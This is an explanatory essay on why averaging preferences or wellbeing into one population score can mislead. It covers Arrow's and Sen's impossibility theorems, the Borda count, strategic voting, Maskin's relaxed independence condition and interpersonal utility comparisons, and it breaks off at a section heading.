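# Why averaging people's preferences or wellbeing into one population score can mislead

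## What is a population score, and what does an average assume?

A population score is a single number or ranking computed from the preferences or wellbeing of many people. Examples include a country's mean life satisfaction, the total healthy years that a health service expects to gain from a new drug, and the finishing order in an election. Social choice theory, a field between economics and philosophy, is the study of how to build such scores. It began with Condorcet and Borda in eighteenth-century France and took its modern form from the economist Kenneth Arrow in the 1950s.

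The most familiar population score is the average. Suppose a choice between two policies will affect five people, and a number from 0 to 10 stands for how well each person's life goes under each policy.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Policy B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 6.6 |

B has the higher average. Four people are each two points better off than under A, and the fifth is five points worse off, for a net gain of three points. But the average of 6.6 doesn't show that one person is at 1. It would be the same if all five were at 6.6. B would still have the higher average, at 6.4, even if the fifth person were at 0, the bottom of the scale.

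B may still be the right choice. Four of the five people do better under it, and plenty of ordinary public decisions also benefit most people but not everyone. But reducing five lives to one number requires some assumptions.

### Preferences, wellbeing, rankings and utilities

A person's preferences are what they want or would choose, and their wellbeing is how well their life goes. People often want what is good for them, but they sometimes want things that do them no good, and sometimes misjudge what a change will be like to live with. Philosophers also disagree about what wellbeing is. On a hedonic view, it consists of pleasant experience. On a desire view, it consists of getting what one wants. On an objective-list view, it consists of having certain goods, such as health or friendship, whether or not one wants them.

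The result can differ considerably depending on whether the input is wellbeing or preferences. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which tells British officials how to count wellbeing when they assess a project, discusses a study of flooded homes that the company Anglian Water commissioned. For homes where sewage had come inside, comparing the life satisfaction of affected and unaffected customers implied a loss of about £145,000 per property. Surveys that asked customers about their preferences gave £101,500. The Treasury attributes the gap to technique, since the wellbeing figures came from real floods and the surveys asked about reducing the risk of a hypothetical one. The gap is therefore weak evidence that preferences and wellbeing themselves diverge, but an analyst who needs a single figure still has to choose between the two.

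The information each person supplies can be ordinal or cardinal. A preference ranking is *ordinal* because it orders the options from best to worst without showing how much better one is than another. A utility is *cardinal* because it is a number for how good an option is for a person, and the size of the differences is meaningful. A person's utilities determine their ranking, but not the other way round. If the five people in the example only vote, B wins four to one, and the result would be the same if the fifth person stood to fall from 6 to 5.9 instead of from 6 to 1.

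Votes and averages agree in the example only because of the particular numbers. If B brought the first four people to 6.5 instead of 8, they would still prefer it and B would still win the vote four to one, but its mean would be 5.4 and A would have the higher mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* cites a general result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey. When people have different amounts at stake in a choice between two options, simple majority voting does not in general maximise total utility, but weighting each person's vote by their stake does.

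### From many inputs to one score

An *aggregation rule* is any procedure that turns individual rankings or utilities into a collective ranking, choice or score. Formally, it is a function that assigns one collective output to each *profile*, which is the list of everyone's inputs. Majority rule is an aggregation rule, and so is dictatorship, where the output copies the input of one chosen person.

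There are many other possible rules. With three voters, two options and no abstentions, the voters can fill in their ballots in eight ways. For each of the eight, a rule can return the first option, the second, or a tie, so there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules even for an election this small. Most of them are silly, but averaging is still one choice among many and needs an argument like any other.

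Economists call a rule that ranks whole states of society a *social welfare function*. Arrow used the term for rules that take in rankings. Amartya Sen later extended the framework to rules that take in utilities, and the best known of those is the utilitarian one. If *uᵢ(x)* stands for the utility of person *i* under option *x*, then *x* ranks at least as high as *y* exactly when

*u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x) ≥ u₁(y) + u₂(y) + … + uₙ(y)*.

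Average utility is this sum divided by *n*, the number of people. If the same people exist under every option, the sum and the average rank the options in the same order, because every sum is divided by the same *n*. For example, a sum of 33 beats 30, and an average of 6.6 beats 6.0. The two can rank options differently when the number of people varies. If a sixth person joins policy A at a level of 5, the sum rises from 30 to 35 while the average falls from 6.0 to about 5.8.

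Adding utilities requires an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that one person's gain, or level of wellbeing, is larger than another's. "The fifth person under B is worse off than the first person under A" is a comparison of levels, while "the fifth person loses two and a half times as much as the first person gains" is a comparison of gains and losses. For a fixed group of people, ranking options by the sum or the average requires only comparisons of gains and losses. Many of the problems discussed later arise because the ranking can be calculated without asking who is badly off.

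### Why people use averages anyway

The usual argument for averaging, that it counts everyone equally, is a good one. Each of the five people's scores gets a weight of one fifth, regardless of the person's rank, wealth or friends on the council. If the first and fifth people swapped scores under B, the mean would still be 6.6.

An average also responds to every gain. In its 2025 guidelines for statisticians, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, recommends the mean for reporting life satisfaction, for roughly this reason. Because a scale from 0 to 10 has only eleven possible answers, the median and the most common answer can stay the same when people's lives change. If the fifth person's score under B rises from 1 to 5, the median stays at 8 while the mean rises from 6.6 to 7.4.

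Averages also allow decisions about populations too large for anyone to consider each life individually. The World Happiness Report, for example, ranks countries each year by their average score. Gallup asks people in more than 140 countries to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, and the report averages the answers over three years. In the 2026 edition, Finland came first for the ninth year running with 7.764, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre (2026) at Oxford. Developers who train language models on the pooled judgements of many raters face a similar problem of scale and use a similar solution.

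Health agencies use totals to decide how to allocate resources, whereas country rankings mostly just inform readers. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses which treatments England's health service should pay for. NICE justifies its method in its manual as a way to get the most health from a fixed budget. It measures health in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. Analysts give each state of health a value, usually on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0, and multiply it by the time a patient spends in that state, so ten years at 0.7 make seven QALYs. The value combines both kinds of input described earlier. Patients report their own health on a standard questionnaire, and the preferences of a representative sample of the public determine how much each reported state is worth.

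In 2016 NICE turned down Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis drug that cost between £200,000 and £350,000 per QALY gained, when the agency's usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000. *NICE's new methods*, a paper on how the agency sets priorities, gives the standard defence of such decisions. Money for a new drug is taken from other patients' existing care, and their health suffers as a result. Those patients tend to be anonymous, and nobody campaigns for them. Adding everyone's health into one total is a way to make sure they count too. This seems to me the best practical argument for population scores, and critics of averaging sometimes underrate it.

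NICE sometimes departs from a simple total, though. Its manual gives a QALY the same weight whoever receives it, "except in specific circumstances", and the exceptions can be large. The standard limit is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, but NICE uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000 for ultra-rare diseases.

The Treasury values life satisfaction in money, using a unit called the WELLBY. One WELLBY is one point on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year, and officials value it at £13,000 in 2019 prices. On this method, moving the five people from A to B for a year would bring gains worth £104,000 and a loss worth £65,000, a net benefit of £39,000. The approach still has political backing. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that in June 2026 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pointed to the guidance and told MPs that a February update to the Treasury's main appraisal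 manual had reaffirmed the importance of considering wellbeing.

The OECD advises governments to report, along with the mean, how many people fall below some threshold and how far apart the top and bottom fifths of the population are. Britain's Office for National Statistics leads with a threshold figure. Its *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026) reports that 4.9% of adults had low life satisfaction, meaning a score of 4 or less, at the end of 2025. For the five people, the same measure would be zero under A and 20% under B.

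### The assumptions

Someone who chooses between policies by their average is relying on four assumptions.

1. **Individual inputs combine consistently.** Numbers always do, because averages of numbers cannot run in a circle. Rankings may not, and Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of modest-looking conditions.
2. **Scales match across people.** A point has to be worth the same to everyone. Suppose the fifth person is sparing with numbers, so that each of their points stands for twice as much as anybody else's. Correct for that by doubling their scores, and A totals 36 against 34 for B. The choice flips, though nothing about the five lives has changed. The Treasury lists this assumption openly, along with a related one, that the step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as the step from 7 to 8.
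3. **One person's gain can offset another's loss.** The £39,000 is a benefit to the group only if £104,000 of gains to four people can make up for £65,000 of loss to somebody else. The fifth person receives none of it.
4. **The set of people is fixed.** The average compares the same five people under A and under B. Policies that affect births, deaths or migration change who is in the count as well as how they fare.

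Each of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. A perfect measure of wellbeing would show whether people's scales match, but not whether four people's gains make up for a fifth person's loss. Someone else may accept trading gains against losses without knowing how large they are. A fixed group of five people can produce circular rankings. A policy that changes who is born raises its own difficulty, even among people who agree on measurement and trade-offs.

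A remedy for one problem may therefore do nothing for another. Larger surveys and better questionnaires are a sensible reply to a critic who doubts that one person's 6 is the same as another's. But they don't answer a critic who accepts every number in the table and still thinks that nobody should end up at 1 so that four others can have 8. Harsanyi's theorem, the best-known formal argument for adding utilities up, responds to this second objection, starting from premises about how people and societies should choose under risk.

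## Can many people's rankings be combined into one consistent ranking?

People's rankings can be combined into one consistent ranking when there are only two options, but problems start with a third. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds in the right direction when someone changes sides. Of the 6,561 possible rules for three voters, only majority rule meets all four conditions.

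### Condorcet's cycle

Suppose three people rank three options.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each of these preferences is held by a majority, but together they form a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences do not give the group one. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

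A committee could still reach a decision by voting in rounds, but the order of the rounds would determine the result. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If the first vote is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. The option left out of the first round always wins, so a chair who knows everyone's rankings can choose the winner by setting the order of the votes.

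Three voters can rank three options without ties in 216 combinations, and 12 of those (under 6%) produce a cycle. If every combination were equally likely, the share would grow with the number of voters and options, and large electorates would often cycle. But real opinions aren't random, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice notes that even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer.

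### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet had found a fault in one rule. Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, instead listed properties that any decent rule ought to have and asked which rules have them all. He published the answer in *Social Choice and Individual Values* in 1951 and restated his conditions in the second edition in 1963.

The usual modern version has five conditions. *Rᵢ* is person *i*'s ranking, *x Rᵢ y* means that person *i* ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, and *x Pᵢ y* means that person *i* ranks *x* above *y*. The same letters without a subscript stand for the collective ranking that the rule *F* produces, and a prime mark (′) indicates a second profile.

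| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives a result for every possible profile of rankings | *F(R₁, …, Rₙ)* exists for every list of rankings *R₁, …, Rₙ* |
| Ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | *x R y* or *y R x*; and if *x R y* and *y R z*, then *x R z* |
| Unanimity (Pareto) | If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, the collective ranking puts *x* above *y* | If *x Pᵢ y* for every *i*, then *x P y* |
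| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how individuals rank *x* against *y* | If every *Rᵢ* orders *x* and *y* as *Rᵢ′* does, then *R* orders them as *R′* does |
| Non-dictatorship | No one person's strict preferences always prevail | There is no *j* such that *x Pⱼ y* implies *x P y* in every profile, for every *x* and *y* |

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions, though a rule can meet any four. Majority voting on each pair fails only the ordering condition, as Condorcet's example shows. Dictatorship fails only the last condition. A ranking fixed in advance, regardless of what anybody wants, fails only unanimity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow called his conditions value judgments and accepted that there can be good reason to use a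 rule that breaks them.

### How the proof works

The standard proof uses the idea of a *decisive* group. A group is decisive for *x* over *y* if the collective ranking puts *x* above *y* whenever all the group's members do, however everyone else ranks them. The unanimity condition makes the whole population decisive over every pair. The proof starts with that group and shows that smaller and smaller groups are also decisive, until only one person is left.

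The first step is to show that a group that is decisive for one pair of options is decisive for every pair. Suppose a group gets its way on *x* over *y* even when everyone outside the group disagrees, and let *z* be a third option. Suppose also that the members all rank *x*, then *y*, then *z*, while the outsiders all put *y* above both *x* and *z*. The collective ranking has *x* above *y* because the group gets its way, and *y* above *z* because everyone prefers *y* to *z*. By the ordering condition, it must also have *x* above *z*. But the outsiders could have ranked *x* and *z* either way round, and by independence only people's rankings of *x* against *z* can affect this result, so the group is decisive for *x* over *z*. A mirror-image argument shows that it is decisive for *z* over *y*, and repeating the two arguments extends the result to every other pair.

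The next step is to shrink the group. Take a decisive group with at least two members, split it into a left half and a right half (they needn't be equal), and give the population a Condorcet cycle:

- the left half ranks *x*, *y*, *z*;
- the right half ranks *y*, *z*, *x*;
- everyone else ranks *z*, *x*, *y*.

Both halves prefer *y* to *z*, so the collective ranking has *y* above *z*. If it also has *x* above *z*, the left half has prevailed against everyone else, because only its members prefer *x* to *z*. If it doesn't, *x* is no higher than *z*, so *y* must be above *x*, and the right half has prevailed against everyone else, because only its members prefer *y* to *x*. Either way, a smaller group has decided the ranking of one pair against everyone else's preferences, so by the first step it is decisive over every pair.

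In a finite population, repeating the split eventually leaves a decisive group of one person, a dictator, which the fifth condition forbids. The argument relies mainly on independence, which extends a conclusion about one contrived profile to every profile with the same individual rankings of the pair in question.

### What independence excludes

Almost every familiar voting method that uses rankings of three or more options breaks the independence condition. The clearest case is the *Borda count*, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. An option gets one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it, so with three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the third gets 0. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A.

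| | From the three voters | From the two voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B wins by 7 to 6, although three of the five voters prefer A to B. Without C, the points are 1 and 0, and A wins by 3 to 2, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. C was never a serious contender, since all five voters prefer B to it.

Strictly, Arrow's condition compares two sets of voters' rankings of the same options, so it doesn't cover adding or removing an option. Arrow himself confused this point by illustrating the condition with a candidate who dies after the polls close. But the Borda count fails the strict version too. If C stays on the list and the two voters move it from second place to last, so that they rank B, A, C, then A gets 8 points and B gets 7, though again nobody has changed their ranking of A against B.

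The Borda count is a form of averaging. Dividing the totals by five gives B a mean of 1.4 and A a mean of 1.2. An analyst would get the same figures by treating each ranking as a utility scale with equal steps between places. The number of steps between A and B depends on which other options are on the list, so the average does too. The same dependence can arise in language models trained on pooled comparisons, as a later section explains.

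It is debatable whether this dependence is a defect. Gerry Mackie, a political theorist, uses the 2000 US presidential election to argue that Arrow's condition is too strong. The condition prevents voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln from affecting the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush, which seems right. But it also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and was relevant in the ordinary sense of the word.

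### Incentives to misreport

A rule that uses the whole ranking also gives people a reason to falsify it. Suppose one voter ranks A, B, C, D and two others rank B, A, C, D. With Borda points of 3, 2, 1 and 0, B beats A by 8 to 7. If the first voter falsely ranks B last and submits A, C, D, B, then B drops to 6 points and A wins with 7. When critics raised this problem, Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was intended for honest people. Nicholas of Cusa, who recommended a similar method for electing Holy Roman Emperors in the fifteenth century, wanted the voters to swear oaths and rid themselves of sin before voting.

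Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that rules other than Borda have this problem too. If a rule accepts every profile, always picks a single winner, and can elect at least three different options, then either it is a dictatorship or there is some profile at which somebody gets a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. A dictatorship avoids this problem because the dictator has nothing to gain by lying and nobody else's ballot matters.

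The theorem doesn't establish that people will lie, and a voter usually needs to know a good deal about the other ballots to find a lie that helps. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed in 1989 that for some rules, finding such a lie is computationally intractable, at least in the worst case. Tactical voting is also not always bad. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees give the example of a Nader supporter who voted for Gore and did prefer Gore to Bush. Still, acting on a population score computed from people's reports gives those people a stake in what they report.

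### Unanimity against a personal sphere

Arrow's conditions don't cover rights, but Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, added one that does. He started from the common complaint that majority decisions can override personal choices, such as when someone wants pink walls in their own home but most of the neighbours would prefer white. Sen's condition, *minimal liberalism*, is that at least two people each have some pair of options on which their own preference settles the collective ranking. This is a weak requirement, since a liberal would want such protection for everyone and over much more than one pair.

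Sen's example involves two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd would most enjoy the thought of Prude having to read the book. Prude would rather suffer through it than let Lewd have it. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, so the collective ranking should put "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is Prude's business, so "nobody reads it" should go above "Prude reads it". But both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so unanimity requires putting "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", which completes a cycle. Sen proved that no rule that accepts every profile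 can satisfy both unanimity and minimal liberalism and always avoid cycles.

A rule that avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up independence is still subject to Sen's, because Sen's conditions don't include independence. Sen's argument also applies to adding up utilities instead of combining rankings. A sum of utilities never produces a cycle and always respects unanimity, so in a case like this one it has to override Lewd or Prude on a matter that is nobody else's business. The sum counts Lewd's amusement at Prude's discomfort like any other satisfaction.

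One response is to exclude meddlesome preferences of this kind before adding anything up. This works, but somebody has to decide which preferences are meddlesome, and that can't be settled by an aggregation rule. Another response, from Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura (1992), is that Sen misdescribed rights. On this kind of view, a right gives a person control over an action and doesn't determine where the outcome belongs in a social ranking. Some conflict remains, though, because if Lewd and Prude each decide for themselves, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, and both would have preferred it the other way round.

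### Majorities on connected questions

Majority voting can produce contradictions on yes-or-no questions as well as cycles in rankings. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. By law, the defendant owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
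| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager raised this problem for courts in 1986, and philosophers now call it the *discursive dilemma*. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved more generally that when propositions are linked in this way, no rule can work for every combination of consistent individual views, give everyone equal weight, apply the same standard to every proposition, and always return a complete and consistent set of collective views.

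A court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises, in which case the defendant pays, or only on the conclusion, in which case the defendant doesn't. A pollster who asks the public separately about taxes, spending and borrowing faces the same problem. The three majority answers may not form a consistent budget, and no single respondent may have given all three.

### Ways round the theorem

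The oldest way around Arrow's theorem is to give up universal domain. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied *single-peaked* preferences, where the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is in either direction from their favourite point. The Stanford entry on Arrow gives the example of three bears who must share one pot of porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible, Mama likes it as cold as possible, and Baby wants it warm but prefers hot to cold. Majorities prefer warm to hot, hot to cold, and warm to cold, so the collective ranking is consistent. Black proved that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always produces a consistent ranking, and its top option is the favourite of the median voter, who is Baby in this example.

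No arrangement of A, B and C along a line makes the rankings of Condorcet's three voters single-peaked (Morreau 2025, *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*). If their rankings were single-peaked, no voter would rank the middle option last, but in Condorcet's cycle every option is some voter's last choice.

Single-peakedness is plausible for a tax rate or a thermostat setting, and some evidence from deliberative polls suggests that discussion brings people's rankings closer to it. It is much less plausible for decisions about who gets what. Suppose three self-interested people vote on how to split £100. A split of 60, 40 and 0 loses to one of 0, 60 and 40, because the second and third people gain. That split loses to 40, 0 and 60, because the first and third people gain. That in turn loses to the original split, because the first and second people gain. The majority's preferences cycle even though each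 person simply wants more money. Black's solution is therefore least likely to work for questions about distribution, which a wellbeing score is often meant to settle.

Weakening the ordering condition doesn't help much. In 1969 Gibbard considered rules whose strict preferences must be consistent but whose ties need not be. If such a rule meets Arrow's other conditions, it always creates a group of oligarchs, each of whom can veto any collective preference. The group can include everybody, but then the rule puts one option above another only when the whole population agrees, and most real choices end in a tie.

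Another possibility is to choose by lottery. The three options in Condorcet's cycle are in symmetrical positions, so giving each a one-third chance is fairer than picking one outright. Drawing one voter at random and adopting that voter's favourite also removes the incentive to lie, because a ballot only matters if it is drawn. But this method can select an option that nearly everybody hates. More refined versions, called maximal lotteries, are discussed later among the tools for AI designers. A lottery also produces only a decision, so it doesn't help someone who needs a ranking of all the options.

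### Maskin's weaker independence condition

The other way around Arrow's impossibility theorem is to relax the independence condition without dropping it. The Harvard economist Eric Maskin argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024; in print in the *Journal of Political Economy*, February 2025) that Arrow's version of the condition excludes useful evidence about how strongly people feel.

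Maskin argues that a ranking contains a little information about how strongly someone prefers one option to another. If an outside observer knows only that someone prefers *x* to *y*, the observer should expect a larger gap in utility between them when the person ranks *z* between the two than when *z* is above or below both. Suppose the three options have utilities of 9, 5 and 2. The gap between *x* and *y* is 9 − 2 = 7 if *z* is in the middle, 9 − 5 = 4 if *z* is at the bottom, and 5 − 2 = 3 if *z* is at the top. An observer with no prior information distinguishing the options should treat these three assignments as equally likely. The same reasoning applies to any three different utility levels, so the expected gap is larger when *z* is in the middle.

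His modified condition therefore allows the collective ranking of *x* and *y* to depend on which of the two each person prefers and how many other options that person ranks between them. If neither changes for anyone, the collective ranking of *x* and *y* must stay the same.

Maskin then proves that exactly one rule satisfies this condition together with universal domain and a few undemanding requirements, and that rule is the Borda count. The requirements are that:

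- all voters count equally;
- all options count equally;
- the rule responds positively when an option gains support;
- small shifts in the mix of voters don't make the collective ranking jump from one strict order to its reverse without passing through a tie;
- if separate groups all arrive at the same strict ranking, the option at the top stays there when the groups are pooled.

Unanimity and non-dictatorship then follow. Nearly every voting method in use meets the listed requirements, so the modified independence condition separates Borda from the rest. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) explores rules that remain possible when the other requirements are weakened. Maskin credits Gendler with a three-option rule that meets every requirement except the one about pooled groups. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, an idealisation of a very large electorate.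 *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite electorates by adding a requirement that a small change in voters' preferences shouldn't have an outsized effect.

The theorem is impressive, but the argument for its modified condition is weaker. Maskin says the condition still prevents spoilers, and it does prevent one kind. In his example, based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the Rubio voters had ranked Rubio last instead of first, Kasich would have won. Rubio isn't between Kasich and Trump on those ballots in either case, so the modified condition forbids this change of winner.

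But Maskin defines a spoiler as a candidate who changes the result by moving from last place to first on some ballots. In the five-voter example above, C changes the winner from A to B without being anybody's first choice. All five voters rank C immediately below B, as they might if C were a slightly worse copy of B. B's supporters could then win the election by nominating C. C's position between B and A on two ballots wouldn't indicate strong feeling, because B's supporters would have nominated C to produce that ranking. Maskin responds to worries about his observer by arguing that a society choosing its voting rule well in advance can't know which options will arise. That is a fair point, but it doesn't address people who choose the options once they know the rule.

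Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, relax independence differently. They combine a condition they call Coherent IIA with five widely accepted ones and arrive at Split Cycle, which discards the narrowest majority in each cycle and keeps the others. The five voters' majorities contain no cycle, so A wins under Split Cycle, whereas B wins under Borda. Both ways of relaxing independence sound reasonable, but they lead to rules that choose different winners from the same votes.

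### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

Arrow proved that every rule for combining people's rankings breaks at least one of his conditions for some set of rankings. A rule could still work well nearly all the time, so the political scientist William Riker went well beyond the theorem when he took it to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so it doesn't by itself refute averaging utilities, which uses information that his framework leaves out. The two policies from the previous section have means of 6.0 and 6.6. Adding a third policy changes neither mean as long as the five people's lives under A and B stay the same. If the numbers mean the same thing for everyone, ranking policies by average utility satisfies all five of Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities instead of rankings.

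Arrow objected to adding utilities for a reason separate from his impossibility theorem. He thought that comparing one person's utility with another's had no meaning, and he built that view into his framework before proving the theorem. Someone who rejects that view can accept the theorem and still average utilities, but only if they can compare utilities between people. Sen later showed that the impossibility returns if each person's utilities are on a scale that can't be compared with anyone else's.

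Asking people for numbers also brings back the incentive to misreport, and makes it worse by extending it to choices between two options. Nobody gains by lying in a majority vote on such a choice, but Maskin notes that people have reason to distort their answers when those answers are averaged. A voter who mildly prefers A can help it by claiming to find B unbearable.

Verbal grades are a compromise between rankings and utilities. If an odd number of people grade each option as "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", ranking the options by their median grade meets Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem doesn't cover this kind of voting. But grading only helps if people use the words in the same way. Michael Morreau proved in 2016 that when people may have very different thresholds for calling something "good", their grades contain no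 more information than their rankings, and an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies.

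## Can one person's wellbeing be measured on the same scale as another's?

Averaging utilities avoids Arrow's theorem only if one person's numbers are on the same scale as another's, and a person's own preferences don't determine whether they are. Suppose two people, P and Q, face a choice between options x and y.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Option x has the higher sum, 1.0 to 0.6. If we double Q's numbers, so that y is worth 1.2 to Q and x is still worth 0, then y has the higher sum, 1.2 to 1.0, even though Q's preferences have not changed.

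Learning more about Q's preferences doesn't show which scale to use when comparing Q with P. The standard way to derive cardinal utilities from preferences, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s, uses the gambles a person would accept. If Q is indifferent between some third option and a coin toss between x and y, the third option goes halfway between them, at 0.3 on the original scale or 0.6 on the doubled one. Both scales predict every gamble Q would take. In general, multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the choices they predict. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, but we can compare the temperatures of two rooms by carrying a thermometer from one to the other, and we have no instrument that can compare P's utilities with Q's.

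### Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem

In 1970, Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds for rules that use everyone's utilities if those utilities can't be compared between people. He ruled out comparisons by requiring the collective ranking to stay the same when any person's utilities are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. With three or more options, only dictatorships meet this requirement and Arrow's conditions of universal domain, ordering, unanimity and independence.

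Restated for utilities, independence means that the collective ranking of x and y can depend only on how much utility each person gets from x and from y. P gets 1.0 from x and 0 from y. Changing the scale can turn these numbers into 0.01 and 0, or 1,000 and 999, or any other pair with the larger number first. A rule that must treat all these pairs alike can use only the fact that P prefers x to y, so it is working with rankings, and Arrow's proof applies to it.

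### What each kind of comparison allows

Sen's framework classifies rules by the comparisons they require. In the table below, *uᵢ* is person *i*'s utility, and the middle column lists the changes of scale that leave the available information unchanged.

| What can be compared between people | Changes of scale that make no difference | Rules that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ*, with a separate constant and positive multiplier for each person | Only dictatorship, given Arrow's other conditions |
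| Gains and losses | *aᵢ + buᵢ*, with separate constants but one positive multiplier | The sum and the average |
| Levels | Any increasing function, the same one for everybody | Maximin and leximin |
| Gains, losses and levels | *a + buᵢ*, with one constant and one positive multiplier | All of these, and mixtures of them |

Maximin picks the option whose worst-off person is best off. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on.

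The two policies from the start of the report show why these rules need different information. Policy A puts all five people at 6, and policy B puts four at 8 and the fifth at 1. Suppose we can compare people's gains and losses but not their levels of wellbeing. Then we can add 10 to the fifth person's score under both policies without changing any meaningful information. The totals become 40 for A and 43 for B, so B still leads by three. But the worst-off person is now at 6 under A and at 8 under B, so maximin switches from A to B.

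Now suppose that only levels of wellbeing are comparable, so relabelling every 6 as a 7 changes nothing real if 1 and 8 stay the same. A still ranks higher under maximin, because its lowest score is 7 and B's is 1. But the ranking by sum switches to A, because A now totals 35 and B totals 33.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that if only gains and losses are comparable, adding up everyone's wellbeing is the only rule that meets Arrow's conditions, treats everyone alike, and ranks an option higher whenever it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that if only levels are comparable, a rule that treats everyone alike must follow the preferences of whoever occupies some fixed position, such as the worst off or the median. Singling out the worst off, as maximin does, requires a further condition of concern for equality. Choosing between the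 average and maximin is therefore partly a moral choice, but it also commits a person to a view about what can be measured.

### Stretching everyone's scale from 0 to 1

One way to make utilities comparable is to stipulate a common scale. Each person's worst option gets 0, their best gets 1, and the others go in between according to the gambles the person would accept. Adding the results is called *relative utilitarianism*, and Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave it an axiomatic defence in 1999. The common scale prevents anyone from gaining influence by using bigger numbers. P's numbers stay at 1 and 0 and Q's become 0 and 1, so x and y tie.

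But this method assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally for everyone. With only two options, everyone who isn't indifferent has one point at stake, so the sum becomes a majority vote. B would beat A by four to one even if, under B, the fifth person would lose their home and the other four would gain a slightly shorter walk to the bus.

The method also breaks independence. Suppose P and Q have a third option, z, which P dislikes twice as much as y (−1.0 on P's original scale) and Q finds exactly as bad as x. On P's new scale, x is at 1, y at 0.5 and z at 0. Q's scores for x and y don't change, so y now beats x by 1.5 to 1. If instead Q finds z especially bad (−0.6 on Q's original scale) and P finds it just as bad as y, then x beats y by 1.5 to 1. In both cases z scores 0 and nobody would choose it, yet it determines whether x or y wins. The Borda count has the same weakness,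 and under either method people who control the list of options can exploit it.

Fixing a long list in advance helps. If the list runs from the worst life anyone could have to the best, giving everyone the same range from 0 to 1 assumes that they all have the same capacity for wellbeing, which is much easier to accept. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if wellbeing is just the satisfaction of preferences, some version of this method is the only way to compare people's wellbeing. He thought the results so unattractive that they counted against that view of wellbeing.

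### Robbins's doubt and the case for rough comparisons

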